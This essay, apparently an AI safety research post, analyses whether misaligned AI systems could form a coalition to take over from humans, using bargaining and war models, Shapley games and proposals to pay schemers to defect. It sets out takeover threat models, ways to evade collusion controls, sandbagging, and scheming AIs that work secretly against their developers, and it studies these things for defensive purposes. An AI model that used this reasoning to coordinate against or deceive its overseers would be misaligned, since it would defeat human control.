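| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Drexler thinks good engineering already favours the last column. A developer with a hard question would ask several different systems for proposals and have others look for faults, so that any one critic could expose a deceptive answer. Each system would keep no memory of its question after answering it. The systems would also have no shared clock, so they would struggle to act at the same moment.

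He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. One critic replied that people choosing between safety methods also need to know how likely each is to work. Another noted that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. Adding members can help a plot if they are spares, or hurt it if the plot can't succeed without them.

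Specialised systems meet some of Drexler's conditions by default. They differ in training and knowledge, and a plan that needs all of them fails if one defects. The conditions on memory and communication are harder to maintain. A commenter on *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* imagines an AI system that checks a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the structure of a building, with no memory of the first task. Such a system could hardly conspire, but companies increasingly sell agents that work for hours, keep notes and use the internet, because customers find these features useful.

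### Reasons to cooperate anyway

Yudkowsky replies that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to expect that people can make them defect. Systems with different goals can gain from a deal unless those goals are close to exact opposites.

Suppose two systems each want to control the world, and each values success at 1 and anything else at 0. If they expose each other and people shut both down, both get 0. If they first defeat people and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. Even a system with only a 10% chance of winning control would prefer that to being shut down. But the loser would have to accept the result, the same difficulty with lotteries that came up in the debate over merging goals.

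A critic in the same debate objected that this example treats people as an obstacle rather than as a third contestant. If only one of the three can win, an AI system has as much reason to ally with people against the other AI as to ally with the other AI against people. If all three possible pairs were equally likely, the two AI systems would ally against people only a third of the time. Yudkowsky doesn't think they are equally likely, because he expects very capable systems to predict one another well enough to cooperate and thinks people could not predict them well enough to join in.

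Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far beyond human ability, and it is considerably weaker for specialised systems, which may be poor at predicting their partners. He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that people could use them to stop stronger systems a few months later. Drexler disagrees, and thinks systems with focused abilities could help people build and test strong defences before the more dangerous systems arrive.

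*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* offers a simpler argument for Yudkowsky's conclusion. It treats the arguments about decision theory and shared code as plausible but unnecessary. Its examples are oligarchs who hate and fear each other but still exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers that enslaved the same peoples. The essay argues that this happens because the powerful negotiate with each other more often and more easily than with the weak.

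It illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe visited by two rival industrial nations. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The first nation takes the offer seriously, but it meets its rival many times to discuss territory and trade before it next meets the tribe. To win a point in one of these talks, it hints that the tribe dislikes the rival. This makes the rival suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work. Eventually the rival learns of the tribe's offer and makes the first nation a better one. The two nations reach a deal at the tribe's expense, even though each still hates the other more than it hates the tribe.

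The story shows how enemies could become allies through frequent bargaining, without any loyalty. It assumes that the enemies talk to each other more than to the weaker party, which is uncertain for specialised AI systems. A chemistry system and a persuasion system might have less to discuss with each other than with the people who use them, and their owners could restrict or read their messages. The story also assumes that the rival can outbid the tribe.

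One commenter called the argument the essay criticises a straw man, because it assumes that every AI system is completely misaligned. The commenter argued that if some systems are partly aligned, they have a reason to ally around what they share with humanity. The others might then form an opposing alliance of convenience, which the commenter compared to that of Germany and Japan in the Second World War, who would probably have fought each other if they had won.

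Partly aligned systems might correct one another's errors. Suppose two systems share the goal of preserving humanity, but one also aims to remove pleasure from human life and the other aims to increase it. They could compromise by preserving humanity and leaving pleasure as it is. This works only if their errors differ. Even then, people might survive but remain disenfranchised.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a fight

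Parties that expect to fight each other after they win may be unable to form an alliance. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) provides a model for working out when this happens. Fearon asks why rational states ever go to war, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has used the model to study war between AI and humanity, but it applies equally well to two AI systems.

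Suppose systems A and B must divide a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as a fight. This range is 20 wide because a deal spares each side the loss of 10. Such splits exist even if A and B want the prize for completely different purposes.

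The parties can still fail to reach such a deal if they disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects 90 from a fight, and no split of 100 can give both that much. Talking may not help, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing real evidence of strength can put a side at a disadvantage. Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to fight, because that would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

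Similarly, to prove how dangerous it was, a hacking specialist might have to show its partner the security flaws it intended to use, and the partner could then fix them. Specialists are also poor judges of one another's fields, so their estimates of who would win could differ widely.

### Betrayal after victory

Now suppose A and B agree on their chances of beating each other, but defeating humanity would change those chances. Perhaps A's job in the takeover is to seize the data centres, and holding them would raise its chance of beating B from 0.6 to 0.9.

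| | Before victory over humans | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of beating B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A's expected payoff from fighting B | 50 | 80 |
| B's expected payoff from fighting A | 30 | 0 |
| B's share in a deal both prefer to fighting | 30 to 50 | 0 to 20 |

After the victory, A can demand at least 80, so B can expect at most 20. B would do better to fight now, when it can expect 30. A might offer B 40 not to fight, and both would prefer that to fighting. But B has no reason to believe the offer, because A will be able to take more once it holds the data centres.

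This is a commitment problem within the coalition, and it can arise even if A isn't unusually greedy and B understands A's intentions. In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack a rising one even if it doesn't expect the rising state ever to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies the same reasoning to countries and argues that there is a significant risk of war just before one of them develops superintelligence.

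Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that in several kinds of war, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is worth more than the parties would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is worth 30 and peace saves 20. If victory raised A's chance only to 0.75, B could still hope for as much as 35 and would have less reason to fight.

A could also give B part of the prize in advance. Suppose B received everything the prize yielded before the balance of power shifted, and could expect at most 20% of the rest. That early share would have to be at least an eighth of the total value to match the 30 B expects from fighting. States can often make such transfers because they already control land and money. A coalition planning a takeover has little of the prize to hand over before it wins, though its members could give one another money, computing power or access to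 their systems.

The numbers simplify B's choice. B is more likely to refuse to join A, or to report it, than to fight it. If they fought before defeating humanity, neither would win the whole prize, and people would probably notice. If the takeover has a 50% chance of success and failure leaves B with nothing, B's share of at most 20 has an expected value of at most 10. B would have reason to stay out if it expected to get more than that by doing so.

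Allied AI systems could try to keep their relative power steady as they gained ground. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, a practice called compensation, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. AI systems could similarly divide data centres and weapons as they captured them. Powell explains that when each gain changes the balance of power only slightly, the parties can keep adjusting their shares without fighting. An alliance would therefore be easier to hold together during a slow takeover than a sudden one, although a slow takeover would also give people more time to respond.

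Surprise attacks add another danger. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.75 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does. With the same costs as before, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 45. Together that is 110, so no division of 100 will keep both from attacking. Cyberattacks may well give this kind of advantage to whoever strikes first.

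Even a stable balance could take a lot of resources to maintain. Powell points out that a state may choose to fight if guarding against a rival indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. Suppose A has a share of 60 but must devote 15 of it to defences against B, which leaves 45. If winning would let A drop those defences, it would do better by fighting, since it would expect 50 at the original odds.

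### Members who stay useful

So far, A loses nothing by destroying B except what it spends on the fight. Specialisation can change this. Suppose only B can run the chip factories, and the prize is worth only 70 to A without them. After the victory, A expects 0.9 × 70 − 10 = 53 from fighting, so B could receive as much as 47, well above the 30 it would get by fighting early. In this example, B could hope for at least 30 if losing B would cut the prize's value to A by about 11% or more.

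B's leverage depends on what it can do after the takeover, and different specialists would fare very differently:

- A persuasion specialist might be essential while people still control governments and armies, but nearly worthless once they don't.
- A hacking specialist could remain dangerous to its partners, because they also run on computers.
- An engineering specialist that keeps power stations and factories running could retain its position for as long as nobody else learned to do so.

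A persuasion specialist that understood this would want its share of the gains before the takeover, or some lasting power over its partners, such as human followers loyal to it. If it could get neither, it would have good reason to refuse to join, and the coalition would lack an ability it needed. A group of systems with enough combined ability to take over may therefore be unable to make agreements that hold.

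None of this applies to copies that share a goal. If ten instances of one model all pursue the same outcome, an instance's goal isn't set back when another copy takes over its job. A group of general models in different roles might therefore avoid betrayal, but only if its members pursue the same outcome rather than each pursuing its own survival or power.

The number of members also matters, because three rivals can be more stable than two. In a simple model, three systems have strengths of 45, 30 and 25, the stronger side always wins, and fighting doesn't weaken the winner. The strongest system can't defeat the other two together, but it could defeat the second if the third were eliminated. The second system therefore has a reason to protect the weakest, even if the weakest contributes nothing else. The arrangement would end if a single improvement raised the strongest system above the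 combined strength of the other two.

### A deal between American and Chinese systems

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, imagines two misaligned systems that find a way around the commitment problem. An American company, OpenBrain, is racing DeepCent, which stands in for China's leading AI developers. The two countries adopt a treaty and use tamper-evident chips to check compliance. The two sides' AI systems together design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. People believe the treaty protects them, but the real bargain is between the AI systems.

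Fearon's model helps explain why such systems might want a jointly designed successor. If the successor, Consensus-1, controls the resources and faithfully serves both designers, neither designer can use strength it gains later to demand a larger share. But the scenario assumes that the systems can build such a successor and trust it. It illustrates how a coalition might work, but it is not evidence that real systems would behave this way.

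*AI 2027 Response* doubts that the two systems could build a new system that holds both their values. A model's values depend on its whole network, so it may be impossible to extract them and put them into another system in the time available. Given that uncertainty, the two systems might prefer to fight. The response also suggests a "Russian roulette" contract, in which chance decides which system is eliminated, but this would be as hard to enforce as any other lottery.

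The race is closer in a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. In a discussion of the scenario, one reader expects Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty and ownership rights with a robotic police force. The reader also thinks AI systems would take direct control of resources once they had enough military power to stop others from seizing them. Until then, people could still break up the deal by taking back the computers and factories it was meant to divide.

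### What colonial history shows

Several writers use the history of European colonialism to argue that AI systems could ally with each other. European states often fought each other, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves. Local rulers often could not rely on the laws and treaties that Europeans used with each other.

A commenter on *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* disputes this picture, arguing that the colonisers competed fiercely and cooperated little, and that many local peoples allied with one coloniser against another. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the commenter thinks their choice of allies was probably important. The essay's author asks in reply how often such alliances left the colonised better off.

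Rivalry between stronger powers sometimes gave weaker peoples more freedom to act, but seldom control over the outcome. Siam kept its independence between British and French colonies, though it lost land to both powers. Rivals could also cooperate, as at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without consulting the people who lived there.

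The comparison is also weaker evidence for a coalition of specialists than it looks. Britain and France could each conquer territory alone and needed only to avoid interfering with each other, whereas specialists would have to carry out a plan together. The colonies were far from the colonisers' capitals, so losing one rarely threatened a European state's survival. In an AI takeover, the prize would include the computers the members run on.

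The suppression of China's Boxer Rebellion in 1900 is a closer parallel. Eight powers sent a joint force, including Russia and Japan, which were already rivals. Russian troops then stayed in Manchuria, and by 1904 the two countries were at war over Manchuria and Korea. Rational allies might foresee such a war and still cooperate if they expected to gain enough before it began.

### Rivalry as protection

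Wu (2022) argues in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, that several competing AI systems would probably be safer for humanity than one in control. Wu reasons that a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. For example, almost seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. Rivals can usually find a way to counter a breakthrough before one system can use it to dominate everyone. Wu also describes a worst case in which the competing systems enslave people while they are useful and later let them die out.

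That worst case shows a gap in the argument. Rivalry may stop any one system from ruling the others and still let all of them take what people own. A balance of power protects people only if they have enough power to affect it, or if at least one of the systems wants to protect them.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, suggests building such protection deliberately. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how early human groups banded together against individuals who tried to dominate them. AI systems could form a "Leviathan", an alliance with human members that restrains any system seeking too much power. Hendrycks acknowledges that this works only while no system is stronger than all the others combined. He also warns that it would be catastrophic if the AI members used their ability to cooperate against people. The strict limits on communication between AI systems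 that Drexler proposes would make this harder but could also make the alliance less effective.

Others expect AI systems to have little reason for a takeover. If abilities grow gradually, no system will hold most of the power for some time, and each will need to compromise with others. A very capable system could become rich by trading within the law, without the risks of a war. It would also have a selfish reason to respect property rights, because newer systems will eventually surpass it. If AI systems took everything from people once people became weak, older systems might reasonably fear that they would be next. Societies already protect retired people, and people might similarly live on income from property after AI systems replaced their labour.

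Critics reply that AI systems could protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's, as European states did. If the misaligned systems could take over together, they could share everything and leave people out. Whether they would depends partly on whether they could draw a stable line between the owners they protected and those they robbed. A line between humans and AI systems is easy to see, which makes it a natural focal point for an agreement. But the line doesn't guarantee that a weak AI system's stronger partners will keep to it after people have lost their power, so the weak system may prefer laws that protect everyone.

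## What humans could offer an AI system

A specialised system that distrusts its partners could side with people instead. People still own almost everything that a takeover would aim to capture, so they have plenty to offer. But much of what they own will lose value as AI improves, and an AI system might doubt that people would keep their promises.

### What people hold

| What people hold | What would end its value | How long it will probably last |
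|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Robots that can run a whole supply chain, including making more robots | Longer than most office work |
| Chips and power stations | AI systems capturing them or building their own | Until a takeover attempt succeeds |
| Legal recognition and property | The collapse of courts, or AI systems enforcing deals themselves | As long as governments function |
| The ability to punish or switch off | Copies running where people can't reach them | For any one system, until it escapes |
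| Skills the coalition lacks | A new member, or a more general version of an existing one | Perhaps one or two generations of models |

Salib and Goldstein (2026) say in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people are still far better than machines at many physical tasks, such as folding laundry. They don't expect this advantage to last very long. But to do without people entirely, AI systems would need robots that could mine ore, make chips, repair power lines and build more robots. If even one essential job could be done only by people, the systems would still depend on them, so human labour may keep some of its value long after robots have taken over most physical work.

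People can offer an AI system computing time to use for its own purposes, since companies and governments own nearly all the chips and the electricity supply. They can also offer it legal standing. Current law treats AI systems as property, so an AI system can't own anything or enforce a contract, and its owner may confiscate whatever it earns. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks existing legal trends point towards some form of personhood for AI in the United States, perhaps by analogy with corporate rights.

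Threatening to switch a system off is useful in bargaining only if people can also promise convincingly to leave it running when it behaves. Salib and Goldstein point out that a misaligned system already expects people to shut it down or retrain it, so the threat alone gives it little extra reason to behave.

After a successful takeover, the AI systems would control the chips, courts and off-switches, so people could not use these as leverage. Human labour and skills could still be useful to the systems, which would give them a reason to keep people alive. But the systems could force people to work, so needing their labour would not be a reason to leave them in charge.

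### Two specialists and humanity

A simple game shows how much people's bargaining position depends on what AI systems can do without them. Suppose two specialised AI systems, A and B, and humanity can each gain nothing alone. A and B together can gain 60, either system together with humanity can gain 50, and all three together can gain 100.

One standard way to divide the 100 is by the Shapley value. If the parties join one at a time, each can be credited with what it adds to those already there. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

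| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A, H, B | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B, A, H | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, H, A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| H, A, B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| H, B, A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

Humanity's value is 30, almost as much as each specialist's. Now suppose A and B can secure 95 by themselves, and either one with humanity can secure only 5. Humanity's value falls to 3.3, while each specialist's rises to 48.3. The total is still 100, so humanity's value has fallen only because the specialists have a better alternative to dealing with people.

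A gap in the specialists' abilities has the opposite effect. If A and B can achieve nothing without people, and the other numbers stay the same as in the first example, humanity's value is 50 and each specialist's is 25.

A general AI would need people less than specialised systems would. Suppose it can secure 60 alone and 100 with humanity. Humanity's value is then 20, compared with 30 when two specialists had to cooperate to secure the same 60. People did better against the specialists because they could also ally with either one against the other, and a general AI has no partner to win over.

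The game overstates humanity's value by treating it as one party. If two rival groups of people can each supply everything that humanity supplied in the first example, each group's value is 11.7. Their combined value is 23.3 instead of 30, because each group can replace the other.

The Shapley value also measures what each party contributes, which may differ from what it gets. In the first example, a split of 50, 50 and 0 would be stable too, meaning no pair could do better by leaving. And the game assumes that people lose nothing if the specialists exclude them, but in a takeover they could lose most of what they have.

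### Trade as an alternative to attack

Salib and Goldstein use another game to argue that people should give AI systems legal rights for the sake of human safety. Humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is anything that permanently disempowers people. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

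| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack even though both would prefer peace. A treaty wouldn't help, because if either side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it. A promise never to switch the AI off wouldn't help either, because people could withdraw it later, and by keeping it they would lose whatever the AI gained.

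Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then sell people a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3. A successful attack yields 5,000 but ends the exchanges, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 rounds, trade has given each side more than an attack would have.

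The model leaves out discounting, which lowers the value of gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required, but that is not true if the gain stays at 3 per round. If each round has a probability *c* of being the last, the expected gain from trade is 3/*c*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *c* is below 0.06%. The relationship's chance of ending each year would then have to be below about 20% with one exchange a day, or below 0.06% with one exchange a year. The limit would be looser if gains grew over time.

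Salib and Goldstein also say that contract rights can make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But in their table, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace is stable only if each side expects it. They acknowledge elsewhere that law could help by giving both sides a focal point.

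The model has only one AI player. A specialist that needs a partner gains less from an attack, because the attack may fail and the partner takes a share. If two specialists would split the 5,000 equally, and their attack has a 50% chance of success and yields nothing if it fails, each one's expected gain is 1,250. Trade yields more than that after 417 rounds. A coalition of specialists should therefore be easier to keep at peace than a general AI, unless the specialists can trade with one another and do without people.

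Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. They warn that if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, even the rights they favour might stop protecting people.

The argument draws on evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis given a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from groups that remained useful to each other, and AI systems may eventually have no use for human workers.

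### Comparative advantage and its limit

Comparative advantage gives economists a well-known reason to expect human work to keep its value. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty even though Alice is faster, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Betty has the comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less to do them.

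An AI system that was better than people at everything might still hire them if its computing power was limited. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, using them to control repair robots would leave less computing time for finding primes. It would do better to hire people to maintain its servers and pay them, perhaps with a formula for a vaccine.

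The argument depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If a shortage of energy limits the AI, feeding a worker uses energy the AI could use itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's energy supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, given what each already owns, but not that the stronger side will respect what the weaker side owns. Suppose a person's work is worth 5 units a year to an AI system after wages, and the land and energy that support the person would be worth 20. If taking them costs less than 15 a year, the system gains more by displacing the person than by trading.

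Horses had no way to make people worse off for replacing them. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but its work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it.

### When a powerful system might hold back

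The economist Thompson (2026) is more optimistic in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He assumes a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants their resources, which his model represents as zinc. He then removes people's protections one at a time.

If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI trades with them. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals elsewhere, it takes only part of what people produce, because they can move to a rival's territory. If they can't leave, it may still take only part, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has reason to tax it moderately instead of looting it.

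Suppose the AI could seize 100 now and only 10 a year afterwards, or tax people 30 every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it prefers to tax when

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 30, which means δ ≥ 0.78.

Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. He warns that developers who try to make AI systems safer by training them to care only about the near future could make a powerful one more destructive.

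The worst outcome therefore requires that people can't impose credible sanctions, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. Even an AI with only one chance to steal can't take what people haven't yet made. People could produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance, much as some African producers did with bandits before colonial rule. The AI would pay if it was patient enough to wait for delivery.

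Thompson mentions that AI systems could remove people's means of exit by colluding. A successful takeover coalition would do this and also remove the threat of sanctions, so the coalition's patience would be people's only protection from the worst outcome.

An AI's patience protects people only while they produce something it can't get more easily without them. If the AI in the example could make 40 a year itself with the seized land and machines, looting would bring 100 now and 40 a year afterwards, which beats a tax of 30 a year at any level of patience. Thompson's result also concerns how well people live, not whether they control their future. In the cases where the AI taxes people, they have already lost that control, because it rules them as what he calls a "rational autocrat".

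### How leverage fades

Mohseni asks when people would be at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a stricter test than whether the two sides avoid war. People could accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than before, because a powerful AI can make having no deal even worse.

In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, which the AI makes more productive for humans. If resources become five times as productive, people can maintain their old standard of living on a fifth of them. Their payoff from a share *x* is then 1 − *e*⁻⁵ˣ, compared with the 1 − *e*⁻¹, or 0.63, they got from all the resources before.

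An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in return for what they add to its output. Mohseni writes θ for the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people, so the AI would give up at most a share of 1 − θ. If θ is 0.7, it would give up as much as 30% rather than lose human help, and people can get the 20% they need to stay as well off as before. If θ is 0.9, it would give up at most 10%, which is less than they need.

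This condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall capability. A system a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help, but also gives up a thousand times as much with each unit of resources it hands over. A more capable system that can't run a chip factory is therefore in a weaker position than a less capable one that can. This favours people when they deal with specialised systems, as long as those systems' abilities leave a gap that only people can fill.

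Even an AI that depends completely on people might give them little in return. If it bargains hard enough, it gives them only enough to keep them working or what they would get without a deal, whichever is more. Suppose a 10% share is enough to keep human labour and institutions going. People's payoff is then 0.39, about 62% of what it was before AI, unless they would get more without a deal.

People who contribute nothing could still have leverage if they could do enough damage. In the example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if a takeover succeeded. It would resemble the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was meant to launch nuclear missiles even if the country's leaders were dead. But the AI's potential output keeps growing, so the same amount of damage matters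 less each year.

Once people have no leverage, only an AI that cares about them will keep them as well off as before. Mohseni represents this care by a weight α on human welfare, between 0 and 1. For an AI that doesn't need people and can produce κ units from all the resources, α must be at least

κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*),

where *x*ₕ is the share people need and *b* is their payoff before AI. With a share of 0.2 and a payoff of 0.63, α must be at least 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units for each side's welfare, but the required weight approaches 1 as long as the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing relative to people's needs. An AI with limited wants would need to care much less.

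Caring systems could also lose out to less caring ones. If AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, a variant that gives people 20% of its resources grows more slowly than one that gives them nothing. Suppose monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 30% of the resources of each one they catch. The average penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% that the caring variants give away, so the selfish variants still grow faster.

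Much of this follows from Mohseni's assumptions that more capable AI will need people less and that people's power to harm it will shrink in proportion to its output. The first assumption could fail, because new kinds of human work may keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation. Most of the results also treat the AI systems as one party.

Mohseni considers divisions among people. If several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as advanced chip production, can do well for much longer, but it might not share its gains. A coalition of AI systems might need to satisfy only that group.

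### Why people and AI systems might fail to agree

Humans and AI systems may fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit both. The bargaining model of war applies here as it did to rival AI systems. Goldstein uses it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to argue that war between humanity and human-level AI is relatively likely.

Part of the problem is that people can't reliably estimate their chance of winning a war against an AI system. Scores on AI tests don't translate into such an estimate, no such war has ever happened, and researchers can't read a system's plans from its network. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool. If leaders are certain of victory, they will offer an AI system almost nothing to keep the peace. A coalition would be even harder to assess than one system, because people might measure a hacking specialist's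 skill accurately and still not know which other systems would join it.

Humans would find it even harder to commit to keeping a deal. Like the declining state in Fearon's model of war, people facing a quickly improving AI system may prefer to act while they can still win. Mohseni shows that they might halt AI development even when both sides would gain from continuing. A capable system that expected this would have reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it was misaligned.

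Agreements on the most important subjects of negotiation would shift the balance of power between humans and the AI system. Humans would gain power if the system accepted an off-switch and lose it if they let the system improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the system.

A specialised system may be easier to deal with because people could keep some leverage over it as it improves. A hacking system, for example, could become much better at hacking and still need people to run the power stations. People could not rely on this if its next version were a general model.

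Goldstein thinks that if fighting began, it could be hard to contain. Human enemies can limit a war by sparing each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may be in human cities. He proposes giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a border that both sides could recognise. He also suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to act together.

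### Paying AI systems to side with people

Some AI safety researchers propose offering misaligned systems a reward for helping people prevent a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a realistic chance of taking over. Buck (2025), a co-author, explains in a summary, *Linkpost*, that a system strong enough to take over probably wouldn't accept a deal, but a weaker one might have no better option. A specialised system that can't take power without partners is in much the same position as the weaker system.

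The memo *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a formula for when a system should accept. Let *C* be the value to the system of the payment people offer, *T* the value to it of an AI takeover, and *W* the chance that people win even if it works against them. Let *D* be the amount by which working against people raises their chance of losing. The system should help people if

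*C* × *W* > (*T* − *C*) × *D*.

With *C* at 20, *T* at 100, *W* at 0.7 and *D* at 0.05, the left side is 14 and the right side is 4, so the system should help people. If other AI systems promise it an extra 40 after a takeover, that adds 40 × 0.3 = 12 to the right side. The right side is now 16, which is more than 14, so the system should side with them instead.

The condition is simpler for a coalition that needs every member. If one member refuses, the plan fails and people are certain to win. If it joins, the plan succeeds with probability *q*, so it should side with people when *C* is greater than *q* × *T*. In the earlier example of betrayal after victory, B could expect a share of at most 20 if the takeover succeeded, and the chance of success was 50%. People would therefore have to offer B only a little more than 10.

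People would also only need to win over one member of the coalition. If several members are willing to betray the others for a reward, they compete for it, so people can offer less. A coalition that can succeed without some of its members is harder to stop this way, although even a member it doesn't need could reveal the plan.

These figures assume that B trusts the offer. If B puts the chance that people will keep their word at only one in four, they must promise more than 40. People could still gain from the deal in this example, because it removes a 50% chance of losing a prize worth 100. A system that trusted them less might require a promise of more than they could give.

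It would have several reasons for doubt:

- Once people had won, they would no longer need its help and might not want to spend resources on goals they found pointless.
- The people who made the promise might no longer be in charge.
- No court would enforce the promise, because AI systems have no right to make contracts.
- Developers often test models with invented scenarios, so a real offer could look like another test.

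The memo replies that a civilisation made rich by AI could pay generously at little cost, and that many of the people who made the promise would still be alive. Developers could make the promise more believable by publishing it, setting money aside and paying promptly for smaller favours. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more cautious and favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that the AI system doesn't have to rely on people's long-term promises.

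One such deal would reward a system immediately for admitting that it is misaligned. According to the memo, this information could be worth tens of thousands of dollars or more. The reward might be a donation to a cause the system cares about, or retirement in which it keeps running slowly on secure computers, but it should not be anything that could help with a takeover. One option for larger rewards, paid after the danger has passed, is to give a system that cuts the risk of catastrophe by *x* percentage points control of *x*% of the future's resources.

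Developers can't get the same result by training models to confess, because that training would produce confessions whether or not they were true. Payment could create a milder version of this problem, since a harmless model might confess to get paid. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. The commenter also thinks the case for such deals is extremely strong if some misaligned systems have limited goals, because people could satisfy them cheaply.

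Tests with current models would be hard to interpret for similar reasons. A model that accepts an offer may want the payment, or it may be going along with whatever the prompt suggests. A model that refuses might be aligned, or it might not believe the offer.

Other AI systems could also try to outbid people. In the first Shapley example, humanity and A can secure 50 together, so humanity could offer A at most 50 to leave B. B could offer A up to 60 to stay. A couldn't push either bid to its limit, though, because humanity and B could make a deal without A.

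According to the memo, human-level systems will probably find it easier to make deals with people than with future AI systems they have never met, because people can make offers openly and a system can check whether they kept earlier promises. This is less certain for systems that are well above human level and already work together, since they might make secret agreements or find ways to prove that they will keep them.

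## Whether AI systems cooperate better with each other than with people

How much people must offer a specialised AI system to keep it out of a takeover depends on how much it trusts them compared with the AI systems bidding against them. In the last section's example, people had to offer B a little more than 10, or more than 40 if B thought there was only a one-in-four chance that they would keep their word. The figure of 40 assumes that B trusts its AI partner completely. If B gives its partner only an even chance of honouring the deal, that figure falls to just over 20. If B trusts both sides equally, a little more than 10 is enough.

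### The two kinds of partner compared

| Point of comparison | Partner it favours | If the AI systems are copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and richness of communication | AI | Favours AI more |
| Similarity of training | AI, weakly | Favours AI strongly |
| Ability to predict the partner | Neither clearly | Favours AI if the copies are in similar situations |
| Institutions that enforce promises | Humans | No change |
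| Track record | Humans, potentially | One copy's record is evidence about the others |
| What the partner wants | Depends on the goals | Favours AI if the copies share a goal |

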